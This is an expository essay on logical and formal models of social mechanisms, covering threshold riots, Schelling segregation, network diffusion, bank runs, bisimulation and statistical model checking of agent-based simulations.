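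r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

If 60 per cent of people have joined a riot, the share rioting at the next step is the share whose threshold is 60 per cent or less. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r, where r is the share who have joined and F(r) is the share whose threshold is r or less.

The jump also occurs when thresholds follow a bell curve instead of an artificial list. If their average is 25 and their standard deviation is 12, about four people riot. Granovetter found that when the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, the number jumps from about six to nearly a hundred. He could find no obvious sociological explanation for the jump, since the average threshold stays the same. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit him with moving attention from the average interest in collective action to its distribution.

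Chance can have the same effect. Suppose that in a city every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent is equally common, and that crowds of a hundred form at random. A crowd has a 37 per cent chance of containing nobody with a threshold of 0, and about a 14 per cent chance of containing one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. So about half the crowds produce at most one rioter. Two cities with the same mix of people can therefore have different histories of rioting.

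Friendship also affects who joins. Suppose someone has a threshold of 50 per cent, and 48 people in a crowd of a hundred are rioting. He knows 20 of the hundred, including 15 rioters, and friends count double. He therefore counts 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins. When Granovetter's team simulated such networks, the riot of all hundred was fragile, and the most common result with most settings was a single rioter. The crowd that had produced one rioter was much more stable and rarely produced more than five to ten.

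The languages for power and knowledge do not distinguish the two crowds. Everyone in both can join or stay out, so the same formulas of coalition logic are true of both. Their beliefs don't distinguish them either, because people in this model react only to the number of rioters they see, and at the start everyone sees none.

Adding preferences helps, but it does not always determine the outcome. In the first crowd, the only stable outcome is that everyone riots. The altered crowd has two stable outcomes, a lone rioter and a riot of all hundred, since nobody in a full riot would have a reason to leave. It ends with the lone rioter because the crowd starts calm and people react to what others have already done. Granovetter objected that game theorists usually assume simultaneous decisions, which hides this process. In the strike, if the workers could watch one another, nobody would go first,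 because all four have a threshold of 2 by his count. If Ann's threshold were 0 and Ben's were 1, Ann would leave, then Ben, and then Cara and Dan.

Unlike payoffs, thresholds also don't show whether an outcome suits the people who produce it. The sociologist David Matza interviewed delinquent boys, most of whom neither thought it right to commit crimes nor particularly wanted to. But each would have lost status by admitting this, so their thresholds for joining a car theft were low, even though the theft suited hardly any of them.

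### Schelling's model as a program

Granovetter adapted the idea of a threshold from the economist Thomas Schelling, who published a model of residential segregation in 1969 and 1971. In the model, people of two types live on a board, and anyone with too few neighbours of their own type moves. According to *Equilibria in Schelling Games* (2021), Schelling found that large areas where people have only neighbours of their own type are likely to form even if everyone is content with about a third of their neighbours being of their own type.

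Benoit Gaudou, Andreas Herzig and Emiliano Lorini, who had worked on the logic of acceptance, wrote this model in a formal language together with Christophe Sibertin-Blanc. Their *How to do social simulation in logic* (2012) uses a *dynamic logic of assignments*, whose formulas contain small programs. Besides the semicolon for "and then" and the star for "any number of times", which Parikh also used, the programs have these parts:

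- +p makes the statement p true, and −p makes it false.
- φ? continues only if φ is true.
- α ∪ β runs one of the two.

As in Parikh's proof about the cake, ⟨α⟩φ means that some run of α makes φ true, and [α]φ that every run does.

In a simple example, two red people and two green people live on a street of five houses. Each wants at least one next-door neighbour of their own colour, and anyone without one may move to the empty house if that would give them one.

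```
At the start        R  G  R  G  _
After one move      R  _  R  G  G
After two moves     _  R  R  G  G
```

Let g₂ mean that a green person lives in house 2, and so on. The move from house 2 to house 5 is the program

(g₂ ∧ ¬g₁ ∧ ¬g₃ ∧ g₄ ∧ ¬r₅ ∧ ¬g₅)?; −g₂; +g₅

The test checks that the person in house 2 is green and has no green neighbour, that house 5 is empty, and that a green person lives beside it. Joining all the possible moves with ∪ gives a single program, *move*. If *separated* means that the two reds live next door to each other and so do the two greens, then ⟨move; move⟩ *separated* is true at the start.

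Researchers in artificial intelligence call this kind of question a *planning problem*. A planning program for a delivery robot, for example, takes a starting position, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Gaudou and colleagues point out that asking whether segregation emerges within n moves is the same as asking whether a plan of at most n steps can produce segregation. Methods for finding plans can therefore answer questions about social simulations. In the street example the plan has two steps, though no resident has such a plan and each wants only one neighbour of their own colour.

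A plan shows that segregation can happen, but we need the square brackets to show that it must. In the five-house street, [move; move] *separated* is also true, because only one first move is possible and both possible second moves separate the colours. On longer streets, some orders of moves can end with all the reds in one block, while others can end with two red blocks, green people between them, and everyone content. Schelling found that segregation is *likely*, which neither kind of bracket expresses.

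The modeller also has to define segregation. *Dynamic models of residential segregation* (Grauwin, Goffette-Nagot and Jensen 2009) uses an index that compares the average share of a person's neighbours who are of the same type with the share a random arrangement would produce. Suppose the average share is 80 per cent. If the city is divided equally between two types, a random arrangement gives 50 per cent, and the index is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If nine-tenths of the people are of one type, a random arrangement already gives 82 per cent, so 80 per cent indicates no segregation. For one small board, a formula can list every arrangement whose index is above some level, but the list grows quickly with the size of the board.

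The check may also take a very long time, although *DL-PA and DCL-PC* (2014) shows that an algorithm for model checking in this family of logics needs memory that grows only polynomially. A ten-by-ten board whose squares are each red, green or empty has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ arrangements. *Dynamic Logic of Parallel Propositional Assignments and Its Applications to Planning* (Herzig and colleagues, 2019) presents a later version of the logic that allows several changes at once, so it could also represent households that move at the same time.

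Writing the model in logic does not make it a better account of real cities. Grauwin and colleagues note that Schelling's model ignores institutions, income and the social structure of cities. They also take people's preferences as given, although they call the origin of those preferences essential from a sociological point of view. They report, however, that different preferences can produce the same outcome. Even people who would most like an even mix can end up fully segregated if they would rather live entirely among their own type than entirely among the other.

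### Adoption on a network

In Granovetter's basic model, everyone sees the whole crowd. Other logicians have written threshold models in which people respond only to their neighbours in a network. Baltag, Christoff and colleagues, in *Dynamic Epistemic Logics of Diffusion and Prediction in Social Networks*, use two kinds of basic statement, "a and b are neighbours" and βₐ, "a has adopted the behaviour". The operator [adopt] moves the model forward by one round, in which everyone adopts if the share of their neighbours who have adopted is at least θ. Nobody ever gives the behaviour up. The central axiom is

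[adopt]βₐ ↔ βₐ ∨ (the share of a's neighbours who have adopted is at least θ)

A statement about the next round is thus equivalent to a statement about the present one.

For example, in the kite network of four workers, Ann, Ben and Cara are all friends with one another, and Dan's only friend is Cara. Dan starts to wear a union badge, and everyone's threshold is one-third.

1. One of Cara's three friends has a badge, so by the axiom [adopt]β_Cara is true. Ann and Ben each have two friends, neither of whom has one, so they don't change.
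2. Now one of Ann's two friends has a badge, and so does one of Ben's. Both shares are one-half, so Ann and Ben adopt too.

The formula [adopt][adopt](β_Ann ∧ β_Ben ∧ β_Cara ∧ β_Dan) is therefore true at the start. If everyone's threshold is one-half instead, Cara never adopts the badge, and Dan remains the only one with it.

A theorem from network theory explains why. A group is a *cluster of density d* if each member has at least the share d of their neighbours inside the group. With threshold θ above zero, everyone eventually adopts if and only if no group of initial non-adopters is a cluster of density greater than 1 − θ. All of Ann's and Ben's friends are in their trio, as are two-thirds of Cara's, so the trio's density is 2/3. The trio therefore blocks the badge at a threshold of 1/2, because 2/3 is greater than 1 − 1/2, but not at a threshold of 1/3, because 2/3 is equal to 1 − 1/3.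 Baltag and colleagues express both sides of the theorem in their language. The triangle protects its members from an outside influence here, whereas in Chwe's model it made a strike safe by giving them common knowledge.

Their other models add knowledge, so that people adopt only when they *know* that enough neighbours have. If Cara hasn't noticed Dan's badge, badges spread no further, even if the threshold is one-third. If everyone knows who their neighbours are and what they are doing, the models with and without knowledge give the same result. Ordinary threshold models therefore implicitly assume that people can see their neighbours' behaviour. In another version, people anticipate one another's choices. If Ann can see Dan's badge and the friendships around her, she can predict that Cara will adopt, and so adopt at once herself. The same people end up with badges, but possibly sooner.

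How far real people follow any of these rules is an empirical question. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls the logical work on diffusion "philosophically careful but empirically disconnected" and finds that researchers almost never calibrate it against measured diffusion. Sociologists had tried this much earlier using the arithmetic of thresholds without the logic. Granovetter reports that David Dozier used records of the month in which each woman in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. Dozier estimated from 18 of the villages how thresholds depended on women's characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. The threshold model was far more accurate than ordinary statistical methods when these characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but less accurate when they explained less than half. Dozier could not have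 measured some of the characteristics in advance.

### One population and every population

The formula about the badge is true of four particular people. Sociologists usually want a law about populations of any size, with any mix of thresholds, and the languages begin to be inadequate for this.

Baltag and colleagues build the list of people and their thresholds into the logic. Thresholds can differ from person to person, but each distribution of thresholds then has its own logic. Granovetter's two crowds would have different axioms, so no formula within either logic could express what changing one person's threshold does. The formulas also become very long. To express "at least a third of Cara's neighbours have adopted" without knowing who her neighbours are, a formula lists each possible set of neighbours with each set of adopters that makes up at least a third of it. There are 19 such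 cases for four people and more than 10⁴⁷ for a hundred.

*Lighthouse Principle for Diffusion in Social Networks* (2016) instead fixes the network and the strength of influence between its members, and seeks laws that hold for all thresholds. In one example, p adopts a product only under a pressure of at least 7, while q and r can exert only 1 and 5, so r's adoption never leads to p's. With other thresholds on the same network, r's adoption does lead to p's, so neither outcome is a law of that network. On the kite, one law is that if Dan's adoption is enough to bring in Ann, then either it also brings in Cara or Ann would have adopted without Dan. This holds for all thresholds because Dan's influence can reach Ann only through Cara. The law is more general than the result about badges, but it still concerns one network.

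One could replace the named individuals with the "for every" and "there is" of first-order logic, which apply to populations of any size. Spencer (2005), in *The Strange Logic of Random Graphs*, gives a formula for networks in which any two people are at most two steps apart, with v ∼ w for "v and w are linked":

∀v ∀w (v = w ∨ v ∼ w ∨ ∃u (v ∼ u ∧ u ∼ w))

Similar formulas exist for any other fixed number of steps. But a network is *connected* if there is a path, however long, between every two people, and no first-order formula expresses that.

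In two imaginary workplaces of 2,000 people, everyone has exactly two friends. The friendships form a single ring in the first workplace and two rings of 1,000 in the second. A rumour passed between friends would reach everyone in the first but only half the people in the second. Yet anyone who looked at the friendships around a few people at a time would find the same short chains in both. A short first-order formula can't distinguish the two workplaces either, and although a longer one could, it would fail for larger rings. Lecture slides from the University of Washington prove the general result and also show that no first-order formula expresses that a list has an even number of members.

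This limitation matters when a whole population changes at once. Suppose that every pair of people in a large population is linked with the same small probability, so that each person has c contacts on average. If c is below 1, every connected group is tiny compared with the population. If c is above 1, one group, the *giant component*, contains a fixed share of the population, about 18 per cent for c = 1.1 and 58 per cent for c = 1.5. A rumour passed between contacts can therefore reach a large part of the population only if c is above 1.

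Shelah and Spencer proved in *Can you feel the double jump?* (1994) that first-order logic is too weak to detect this change. The probability that a first-order formula is true varies smoothly as c passes 1. For example, the probability that "there are three people who all know one another" is about 11 per cent at c = 0.9, 15 per cent at c = 1 and 20 per cent at c = 1.1. *Monadic second-order logic*, which can also quantify over groups of people, does detect the change. It can express that a network is connected, meaning that every division of its members into two non-empty groups leaves a link between the groups. Shelah and Spencer use a formula that is true when some connected part of the network contains two separate closed loops. In a very large population, this formula is almost certainly false when c is below 1 and almost certainly true when c is above 1.

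Counting requires a different addition. As the example of three quarters of a workforce showed, first-order formulas can express a fixed number but not a share of a population of any size. If the language has a symbol # for "the number of", Cara's condition becomes one short formula for every network:

3 × #(neighbours of Cara who have adopted) ≥ #(neighbours of Cara)

The index of segregation also needs averages. So a language for populations has to combine steps in time with paths, groups, numbers and probabilities, but each of the languages above has only some of these.

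### Robust facts

Even with a suitable language, we still have to choose what to write in it. Istrate explains this with a deliberately simple model. Each agent in a population holds A or B and prefers A. Agents become active in random order and pick A when they do, so everyone ends up with A and keeps it. In a second version, an active agent picks A with probability 1 − ε and B otherwise.

Istrate writes the candidate stylized fact in temporal logic as (∀i)◇[State(i) = A], with ◇ for "eventually". He argues that it fails whenever ε is above zero, and so is not robust. But the formula as printed requires only that each agent hold A at some time. If ε is below 1, an agent who keeps becoming active will eventually pick A with probability 1. A stronger claim, which uses □ for "from then on", does fail. With Aᵢ for "agent i holds A", the possible readings compare as follows.

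| Formula | Meaning | ε = 0 | ε between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∀i ◇Aᵢ | Each agent holds A at some time | true | true |
| ◇∀i Aᵢ | At some time all agents hold A at once | true | true |
| ∀i ◇□Aᵢ | Each agent eventually holds A for good | true | false |

The entries hold with probability 1 in any finite population where agents become active at random for ever.

The statement in the middle row is true but not very informative. Take a hundred agents and ε = 0.05. Once every agent has been active, each holds A with probability 0.95, independently of the rest, so on average 95 of them hold it. The chance that all hundred hold A at a given moment is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Istrate therefore recommends a statement about the long-run distribution, in which each agent holds A with probability 1 − ε. There is one such statement for each value of ε, and the original claim is their limit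 as ε shrinks to zero. He complains that logicians have no concept of the distance between two statements, so existing frameworks cannot express such a limit.

The numbers support his concern with robustness. The chance that all hundred agents hold A rises to 37 per cent at ε = 0.01 and 90 per cent at ε = 0.001, but with a thousand agents it is only 37 per cent at ε = 0.001. The average share in A is 1 − ε whatever the size of the population, so it is a much better candidate for a stylized fact.

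Istrate calls an abrupt change in whether a fact holds, at a critical value of some parameter, a *phase transition*. Granovetter's crowd has one when the standard deviation of thresholds is near 12.2, and the random network has one at an average of one contact per person. Istrate suggests that we trust a stylized fact only if the real society's parameters lie where the fact varies continuously. "Hardly anyone riots" would pass this test for a crowd with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 8. It would fail near a standard deviation of 12, because thresholds are hard to measure before people act, and a survey could easily be too imprecise to distinguish 12 from 12.5.

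The order in which people act can matter too. Istrate proposes looking for an order that breaks a supposed fact, then working out what it would take to rule that order out. In his simple model without errors, the relevant rule is

Scheduled(i) → □[State(i) = A]

An agent who becomes active holds A from then on, but some agent who starts with B might never become active. To conclude that every agent eventually holds A, we also need the premise (∀i)◇Scheduled(i), which means that every agent eventually becomes active. Istrate calls such an activation order *fair* and points out that software could find the premise automatically by reasoning backwards from the desired conclusion.

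In Granovetter's crowd, rioters never go home, so the order in which people react doesn't affect who ends up rioting, as long as everyone keeps getting the chance to do so. The order could matter in another case he considers, where some cautious people join when 50 per cent of the crowd is rioting but leave when 90 per cent is, for fear of reprisals.

Once agents make errors, fairness in Istrate's sense is too weak to guarantee the better stylized fact. Let A mean refusing unpaid overtime and B accepting it, and suppose that each of a hundred workers refuses 95 times out of 100. A manager goes round them all, asking each one repeatedly until they accept, then leaving them alone until the next round. Everyone gets a turn in every round, and every worker refuses at some time, so the fairness condition and Istrate's printed formula both hold. But after the first round, at least 99 of the hundred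 are committed to overtime at any moment, compared with about five if the manager asked people at random. To derive the figure of 95 per cent, we also have to assume that whom the manager asks next does not depend on earlier answers.

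## What a formal language for social mechanisms would need

Even a robust stylized fact needs explaining, so Istrate wants a logic of social mechanisms as well as a logic of facts. He argues that the logics developed for software agents draw too little on what sociologists know. They cover the game-theoretic side of social theory, such as strategies, auctions and what players know about one another. But sociologists explain by mechanisms, which come in families, link into chains and nest inside one another. He challenges logicians to formalise the various notions of a social mechanism and to use the results to recognise mechanisms automatically in simulations.

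A bank run, for example, belongs to the same family of mechanisms as the strike and Granovetter's riot, because people join once they think enough others will. It can start a chain in which the failed bank stops lending, firms lay off workers, and the workers draw on their savings at other banks. It can also contain other mechanisms, since a large depositor may be a company whose board has to vote on whether to withdraw.

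### Rival definitions

Hedström adapted his definition of a mechanism from the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, who in 2000 defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. To formalise this definition, we need names for the entities and activities, a way to describe how they are organised, operators for time, and an operator for "regularly".

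According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), many philosophers now accept a minimal definition of mechanism that omits regularity and so allows mechanisms that work only once. This matters to historians, because the events that led to a particular revolution may never combine in the same way again.

Elster's *A plea for mechanisms* (1998) defines mechanisms as common, recognisable causal patterns whose triggers are generally unknown or whose consequences are indeterminate. Some children of alcoholics drink because their parents did, while others abstain for the same reason. We can't predict which a child will do, but we can often explain it afterwards. A formula like "if these conditions hold, this outcome follows" therefore doesn't suit these mechanisms. Replacing the outcome with "either the child drinks or the child abstains" makes the formula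 nearly empty, and it still leaves out the two causal routes.

The sociologist Diego Gambetta's definition in *Concatenations of mechanisms* (1998) looks easier to formalise. He treats a mechanism as a hypothesis that people in conditions K do x with probability p, and that M is the reason. M can be a form of reasoning or a process the person is unaware of, such as impulsiveness. Probabilistic logics can express all of this hypothesis except the claim that M is the reason.

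Schelling, as Istrate quotes him, regards a mechanism as an interpretation, in terms of individual behaviour, of a model that reproduces the phenomenon to be explained. If so, a formula alone can't be a mechanism, because two people may interpret the same formula differently. In *Social mechanisms and social dynamics* (1998), Schelling also asks whether a mechanism could be purely mathematical and how big a mechanism is, mentioning yawning, inflation and the arms race.

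*Deconstructing Explanation by Mechanism* cites three reviews that list 24, 14 and 9 definitions of "mechanism", and finds only a family resemblance among the ways people use the word.

### A run on a sound bank

Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan each have 100 in a bank. The bank keeps 200 in cash and has lent out the other 200. The loans will bring in 240 next year but would fetch only 100 if the bank sold them today. Each depositor can withdraw 100 now or wait and receive 110 next year. If everyone waits, the bank will have 440, exactly what it owes, so it is sound.

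If one or two people withdraw, the cash covers them and the others still get 110 each. If three withdraw, the bank has to sell its loans to pay them, and the fourth gets nothing. If all four withdraw, they share 300 and get 75 each. A depositor therefore does better by waiting unless all three others withdraw. The game has two stable outcomes: everyone waits, or everyone withdraws and the bank fails.

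In coalition logic, this bank has the same structure as the strike, because any three depositors can make it fail and any two can keep it open. Every formula true of the strike is therefore true of the bank if we read "stopped" as "failed". But the strikers want to stop the line, while no depositor wants the bank to fail.

Coalition logic does capture one remedy, which is for the bank to suspend payments after two withdrawals. Nobody can then make the bank fail, so [N] *failed* changes from true to false. The run is also no longer a stable outcome, because anyone who waits is sure of 110. In *Bank panics and scale economies*, Andolfatto and Nosal (2017) similarly find it "surprisingly difficult" to produce a panic in standard models if contracts are reasonably flexible.

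Epistemic logic adds the expectations. Let wᵢ mean "i withdraws" and Bᵢ "i believes". The depositors' fear is then

⋀ᵢ Bᵢ(⋀ⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ)

In a bank run, each depositor believes that all the others will withdraw. If they all act on this belief in their own interest, they all withdraw and the belief comes true. In pluralistic ignorance, by contrast, the beliefs are false, and announcing the facts corrects them. In the bank run, announcing that the bank is sound changes nothing if the bank's soundness is already common knowledge, because the announcement then rules out none of the possible worlds relevant to what the depositors know about one another.

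Depositors can start a run without being certain that one will happen. If Ann thinks that each of the others will withdraw independently with probability q, she expects 110(1 − q³) from waiting and 100 − 25q³ from withdrawing, so withdrawing is better once q is above about 49 per cent.

News also reaches depositors at different times. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) point out in *Common Knowledge, Regained* that common knowledge can arise over time only if everyone comes to know at the same moment that it has arisen. They propose a definition that doesn't require this. *Common knowledge revisited* describes weaker states of knowledge that match looser forms of coordination, such as acting within a short interval of one another. Another approach replaces "knows" with "believes with probability at least p" at every level. According to *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks*, this approximates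 common knowledge well, but stopping at a finite level does not.

Even with time and probability added, these formulas express only that people expected a failure and that it happened. They are also true of a bank that made bad loans and would have failed whatever its depositors believed.

A probabilistic temporal logic can express how likely a failure is and how soon. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, tests such formulas automatically against a model of a random process. Suppose that each month one depositor needs cash for an ordinary reason. With probability 0.2 a second depositor takes fright and withdraws too, and then with probability 0.5 a third follows and the bank fails. Otherwise, the money is back by the end of the month. The bank therefore fails with probability 0.1 in any month that it is still open, and with probability 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent, within a year. Both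 of the following formulas are true:

- P≥0.7 [◇≤12 *failed*]: the probability of failure within twelve months is at least 0.7.
- P≥1 [◇ *failed*]: the bank is certain, in the sense of probability 1, to fail sooner or later.

But the model represents fright only by the numbers 0.2 and 0.5. The same model would fit depositors who copy one another without thinking, or who keep finding new evidence of bad loans.

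### Changing one cause at a time

A *structural causal model* can distinguish these cases. It consists of variables and, for each variable with causes in the model, an equation that determines its value from those causes. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Ylikoski interprets the arrows in Coleman's diagram in much the same way, as claims about what an imagined intervention would change. For the bank, let R mean that there is a false rumour, L that the loans are bad, E that everyone expects a run, W the number of withdrawals, and F that the bank fails.

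- E is true if R or L is true.
- W is 4 if E is true, and otherwise 0.
- F is true if W is at least 3 or L is true.

| | False rumour, good loans | No rumour, bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone expects a run | yes | yes |
| Withdrawals | 4 | 4 |
| The bank fails | yes | yes |
| The bank fails if we set E to false | no | yes |

The first three rows are the same for both banks, so only the intervention shows that the expectation made the difference in one bank and not the other. Writing [E ← false] for "if we set E to false", we can reasonably define a self-fulfilling run as F ∧ [E ← false]¬F.

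Unlike the payoffs, the model does not explain why four people withdraw when they expect a run. It also has no feedback, although people often expect withdrawals because they have seen some. A modeller can add feedback by using a separate copy of each variable for each day, so that Monday's withdrawals affect Tuesday's expectations. Ylikoski also stresses that such dependencies hold only under certain background conditions. If the government insures deposits, expecting a run is no longer a reason to withdraw, and the second equation fails.

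Another difficulty is that an intervention may change more than its target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers require that it be possible to change one cause in a mechanism without disturbing how the other parts depend on one another. A bank manager who wants to change what depositors expect has to tell them something, and telling them there is no need to panic may itself frighten them.

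In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59 per cent of runs ended in failure, while the strongest tenth seldom failed. They also identified 53 runs that newspapers blamed on misinformation or confusion, the closest real cases to the run on a sound bank. Only 11 per cent of these ended in failure, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent.

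Depositors did run on sound banks, but their fears rarely came true. Sound banks survived by raising new capital, borrowing from other banks or suspending payments for a while. The four-depositor model leaves out these options because the bank is not a player.

The same data show why mechanisms are hard to chain. A run on one bank made runs on others in the same city more likely, and a run on a bank made that bank more likely to fail. But runs that followed other local runs were less likely to end in failure, probably because nervous depositors were also running on healthy banks. Multiplying the average probability of each step would therefore overstate how often one run leads to another bank's failure.

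### Three meanings of "requires a richer language"

The claim that sociologists need a richer language can mean three things. Something may be *inexpressible*, meaning no formula captures it. It may be *impractical*, because the formula is too long to use, too slow to check or different for every case. Or it may be *unexplained*, because a short formula captures it but leaves the sociologist's question open. The usual candidates for what a language of mechanisms needs fall into these groups as follows.

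| Requirement | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The bank fails sooner or later | Inexpressible in coalition logic, but not in temporal logics |
| Probability | It fails within a year with probability 0.72 | Inexpressible in the logics of games and knowledge without added probabilities |
| Causal dependence | It would not have failed if people had expected no run | Inexpressible without interventions |
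| Unnamed populations | Three quarters of the depositors withdraw, whatever the size of the bank | Inexpressible in first-order logic without counting; impractical if we list the cases for one large bank |
| Levels | One depositor is a company with a board | Usually expressible but impractical |
| Meaning | A queue outside a bank is alarming | Expressible but unexplained |

Modelling several levels at once is impractical because the possibilities multiply. Four depositors with two options each can make 16 combinations of choices. If each depositor is a company with a board of five who vote yes or no, there are 2²⁰ combinations of votes, or about a million. A modeller can replace each board with a single yes or no, but then the model no longer shows how the board reached its decision.

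Istrate's case for richer languages is strongest for causal dependence and large populations, and weakest for meaning. Almost any of these languages can express "If there is a queue, people expect a run" in one line. In a town where everyone collects their wages from the bank on Friday, though, a Friday queue alarms nobody. We could add the day of the week to the formula, but we would know to do so only if someone had learned how people in the town interpret queues.

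### When two models are the same

Researchers who compare simulations have to decide when two models count as equivalent. Computer scientists have a strict criterion for *reactive systems*, which are programs that keep responding to their surroundings. Two systems are *bisimilar* if we can match their states, including their starting states, so that:

- matched states agree on every basic statement;
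- whenever one system can make a move from a matched state, the other can make a move of the same kind, and the resulting states also match.

In one bank, customers who enter can choose between withdrawing money and getting advice. In another, a doorman sends each customer to one of two counters, one only for withdrawals and the other only for advice. Both banks allow the same sequences of actions, since a customer may enter and withdraw or enter and get advice. But the banks are not bisimilar, because in the second a customer may enter and be unable to withdraw. The formula [enter]⟨withdraw⟩⊤, where ⊤ is a statement that is always true, means that withdrawing is possible after every way of entering, which is true only of the first bank.

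Matthew Hennessy and Robin Milner proved in 1985 that if each state has only finitely many possible next states, two systems are bisimilar if and only if the same formulas of a simple modal logic of moves are true of both. Istrate points out that bisimilar models therefore share every stylized fact that the logic can express.

He nevertheless finds bisimulation too "microscopic" for social simulation. A model of the bank that records who has withdrawn has 16 states, while one that records only how many people have withdrawn has five. If the only kind of move is "someone withdraws" and the only basic statement is "the bank has failed", the two models are bisimilar, because we can match each set of people with its size. But if we change the second model so that two people can withdraw in one move, the bank can fail after two moves instead of three, and the models are no longer bisimilar. A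 sociologist who wants to know whether a panic can bring down the bank would still treat them as equivalent.

In the theorem, whether two games count as the same depends on what the language can express. The pace of events matters if formulas describe single moves, but not if they describe only the final outcome. Choosing a language is therefore a sociological decision about which differences matter.

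*Mathematical Sociology* (2026), a survey of formal models in the discipline, distinguishes four ways two models can be the same. They may have matching dynamics, describe the same social objects, produce the same observable data, or contain the same mechanism, and in general none of these implies another. The strike and the bank run have the same formal structure but involve different social objects. The run caused by a rumour and the one caused by bad loans produce the same withdrawals and failures through different mechanisms. The survey also proves a theorem about when the available observations cannot distinguish two mechanisms. In such cases, more data of the same kind doesn't help. Correia and colleagues could do more than count runs and failures because they also had the banks' accounts.

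### Formulas as monitors

Istrate uses logical formulas as *monitors*, programs that follow a simulation step by step and signal when some fact emerges, so that the people who rely on the simulation for decisions learn about it. For this purpose, model checking matters more than proving what follows from a set of formulas, which is what interests most logicians. He needs a fast way to check whether a formula is true of the current state and to notice when it becomes true during a run. The second task belongs to *runtime verification*, which engineers use to check software while it is running.

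For example, suppose we want a signal whenever three depositors withdraw within seven days. The monitor only has to store the dates of the last two withdrawals, however many depositors there are. At each new withdrawal, it checks whether the older date is less than seven days back, then replaces that date with the new one.

A monitor that observes only a finite run cannot reliably signal some facts. It can confirm that the bank eventually fails once the bank has failed. It can refute the claim that the bank always stays open, but it can never confirm it. It can neither confirm nor refute "agent i eventually holds A for good", because an agent who holds A may still switch, and one who holds B may still settle on A. That formula separated agents who make errors from agents who don't, so a monitor would need a substitute, such as "agent i has held A for the last thousand steps".

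Mechanisms are harder to detect than facts. The formula for a self-fulfilling bank run describes what would have happened if people had expected no run, so a record of one bank run can't show whether the formula is true. But a simulation, unlike history, can be restarted from the same conditions and random numbers with one rule changed.

### Tools since 2021

Much of the progress has been in *statistical model checking*, which simulates a model many times and estimates a quantity with a stated margin of error. PRISM can calculate the bank's 72 per cent exactly, but it needs the model written in its own language, whereas a statistical checker needs only a simulation it can run. To estimate the same figure to within two percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, the checker would have to simulate about 1,950 separate years.

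The program MultiVeStA automates this. *Statistical Model Checking of NetLogo Models* (Pangallo, Giachini and Vandin, 2025) connects it to NetLogo, a popular platform for agent-based models. MultiVeStA needs to be able to reset the simulation, advance it by one step, and read the value of some quantity. Researchers write their questions in a separate language and set the precision they want, and the program decides how many runs to do.

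One of their test cases was a well-known simulation of the Anasazi, who farmed in what is now Arizona. Earlier researchers had compared the historical record with a single run or an average of 15. Pangallo and colleagues found that periods of rapid growth needed up to 600 runs, while 20 were enough in stable periods. They also found that 14 combinations of parameters fitted the history about equally well, whereas an earlier study had reported a single best combination. In a model of territorial birds, extinction becomes likely once the survival rate falls below a threshold, but it can take more than two years. The original analysis discarded only the first two years as a warm-up period, so it missed this abrupt change, the kind of phase transition Istrate wants researchers to look for.

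Others have applied the method to economics. *Automated and distributed statistical analysis of economic agent-based models* (2022) corrected some wrong conclusions from earlier analyses of a model of a whole economy and a model of a prediction market. *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (2026) studies a large macroeconomic simulation. *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model* (2026) treats a model of economic growth as a black box, without rewriting it in a formal language.

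In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) used MultiVeStA to analyse Schelling's model of segregation. On a 20-by-20 grid, a language model decided which neighbours were similar to one agent, while every other agent followed the usual rule. This made the simulation much slower but did not change the share of contented agents over time.

These tools meet part of Istrate's demand, because the questions are separate from the model, so researchers can ask them of any simulation. But the questions are mostly about averages, such as the expected number of households in a given year. The answers could show that segregation rises, but not by what mechanism. Kroiß's earlier *A Statistical Model Checker for Situation Calculus Based Multi-Agent Models* proposes describing both the agents' behaviour and the requirements on it in one logical framework. That makes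 it easier to ask about particular actions, but a modeller has to write the simulation in that framework.

Some strategic logics also allow formulas to have numerical values. Maubert et al. (2021) verify auctions in one of these, a version of *Strategy Logic* (a more expressive relative of ATL) that can refer to private information. But auctions are designed procedures with known rules, so this work extends the game-theoretic side that Istrate thinks is already well served.

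The work closest to his goal of testing for mechanisms in simulations uses plain English instead of logic. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) simulated four social situations in which language models played the people. They added a one-sentence rule, such as a preference for mixed neighbourhoods, to each agent's instructions and compared the result with an otherwise identical simulation. Twelve of the 23 rules they tried had a clear effect in the predicted direction. But different wordings of a rule about disliking inequality could have opposite effects, which is a drawback of writing rules in English.

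One simulation was meant to test whether cooperation spreads by contagion. Some rules changed contributions in the first period, before any agent had seen what its partners did, so contagion can't have caused that change. A monitor could check for this automatically in every run, because the condition "no agent changes its contribution before it has observed a partner's" is easy to express in temporal logic.

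### One language or several

The rival definitions make it doubtful that a single language could serve for all mechanisms. If its symbol for "mechanism" implies regularity, it excludes Elster's mechanisms and those that work only once. If the symbol doesn't imply regularity, it leaves out what Hedström's definition was meant to capture. Schelling's interpretations can't be part of a formula. A symbol neutral between the definitions would allow so much that recognising a "mechanism" in a simulation would tell us little.

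A general language would also be hard to compute with. Adding names for actions to coalition logic already made satisfiability undecidable. Istrate could reply that he needs model checking rather than proofs, but model checking also slows down as the number of states grows. Some simulation researchers, notably Bruce Edmonds, doubt that expressiveness is the right goal.

*Mathematical Sociology* observes that the field has never had a single mathematical apparatus. For each formal theory, the theorist has to specify the social units, what the variables mean, how they change, how the individual and collective levels connect, and what one could observe. The mathematics does not determine any of these choices, so a more powerful language would not determine them either.

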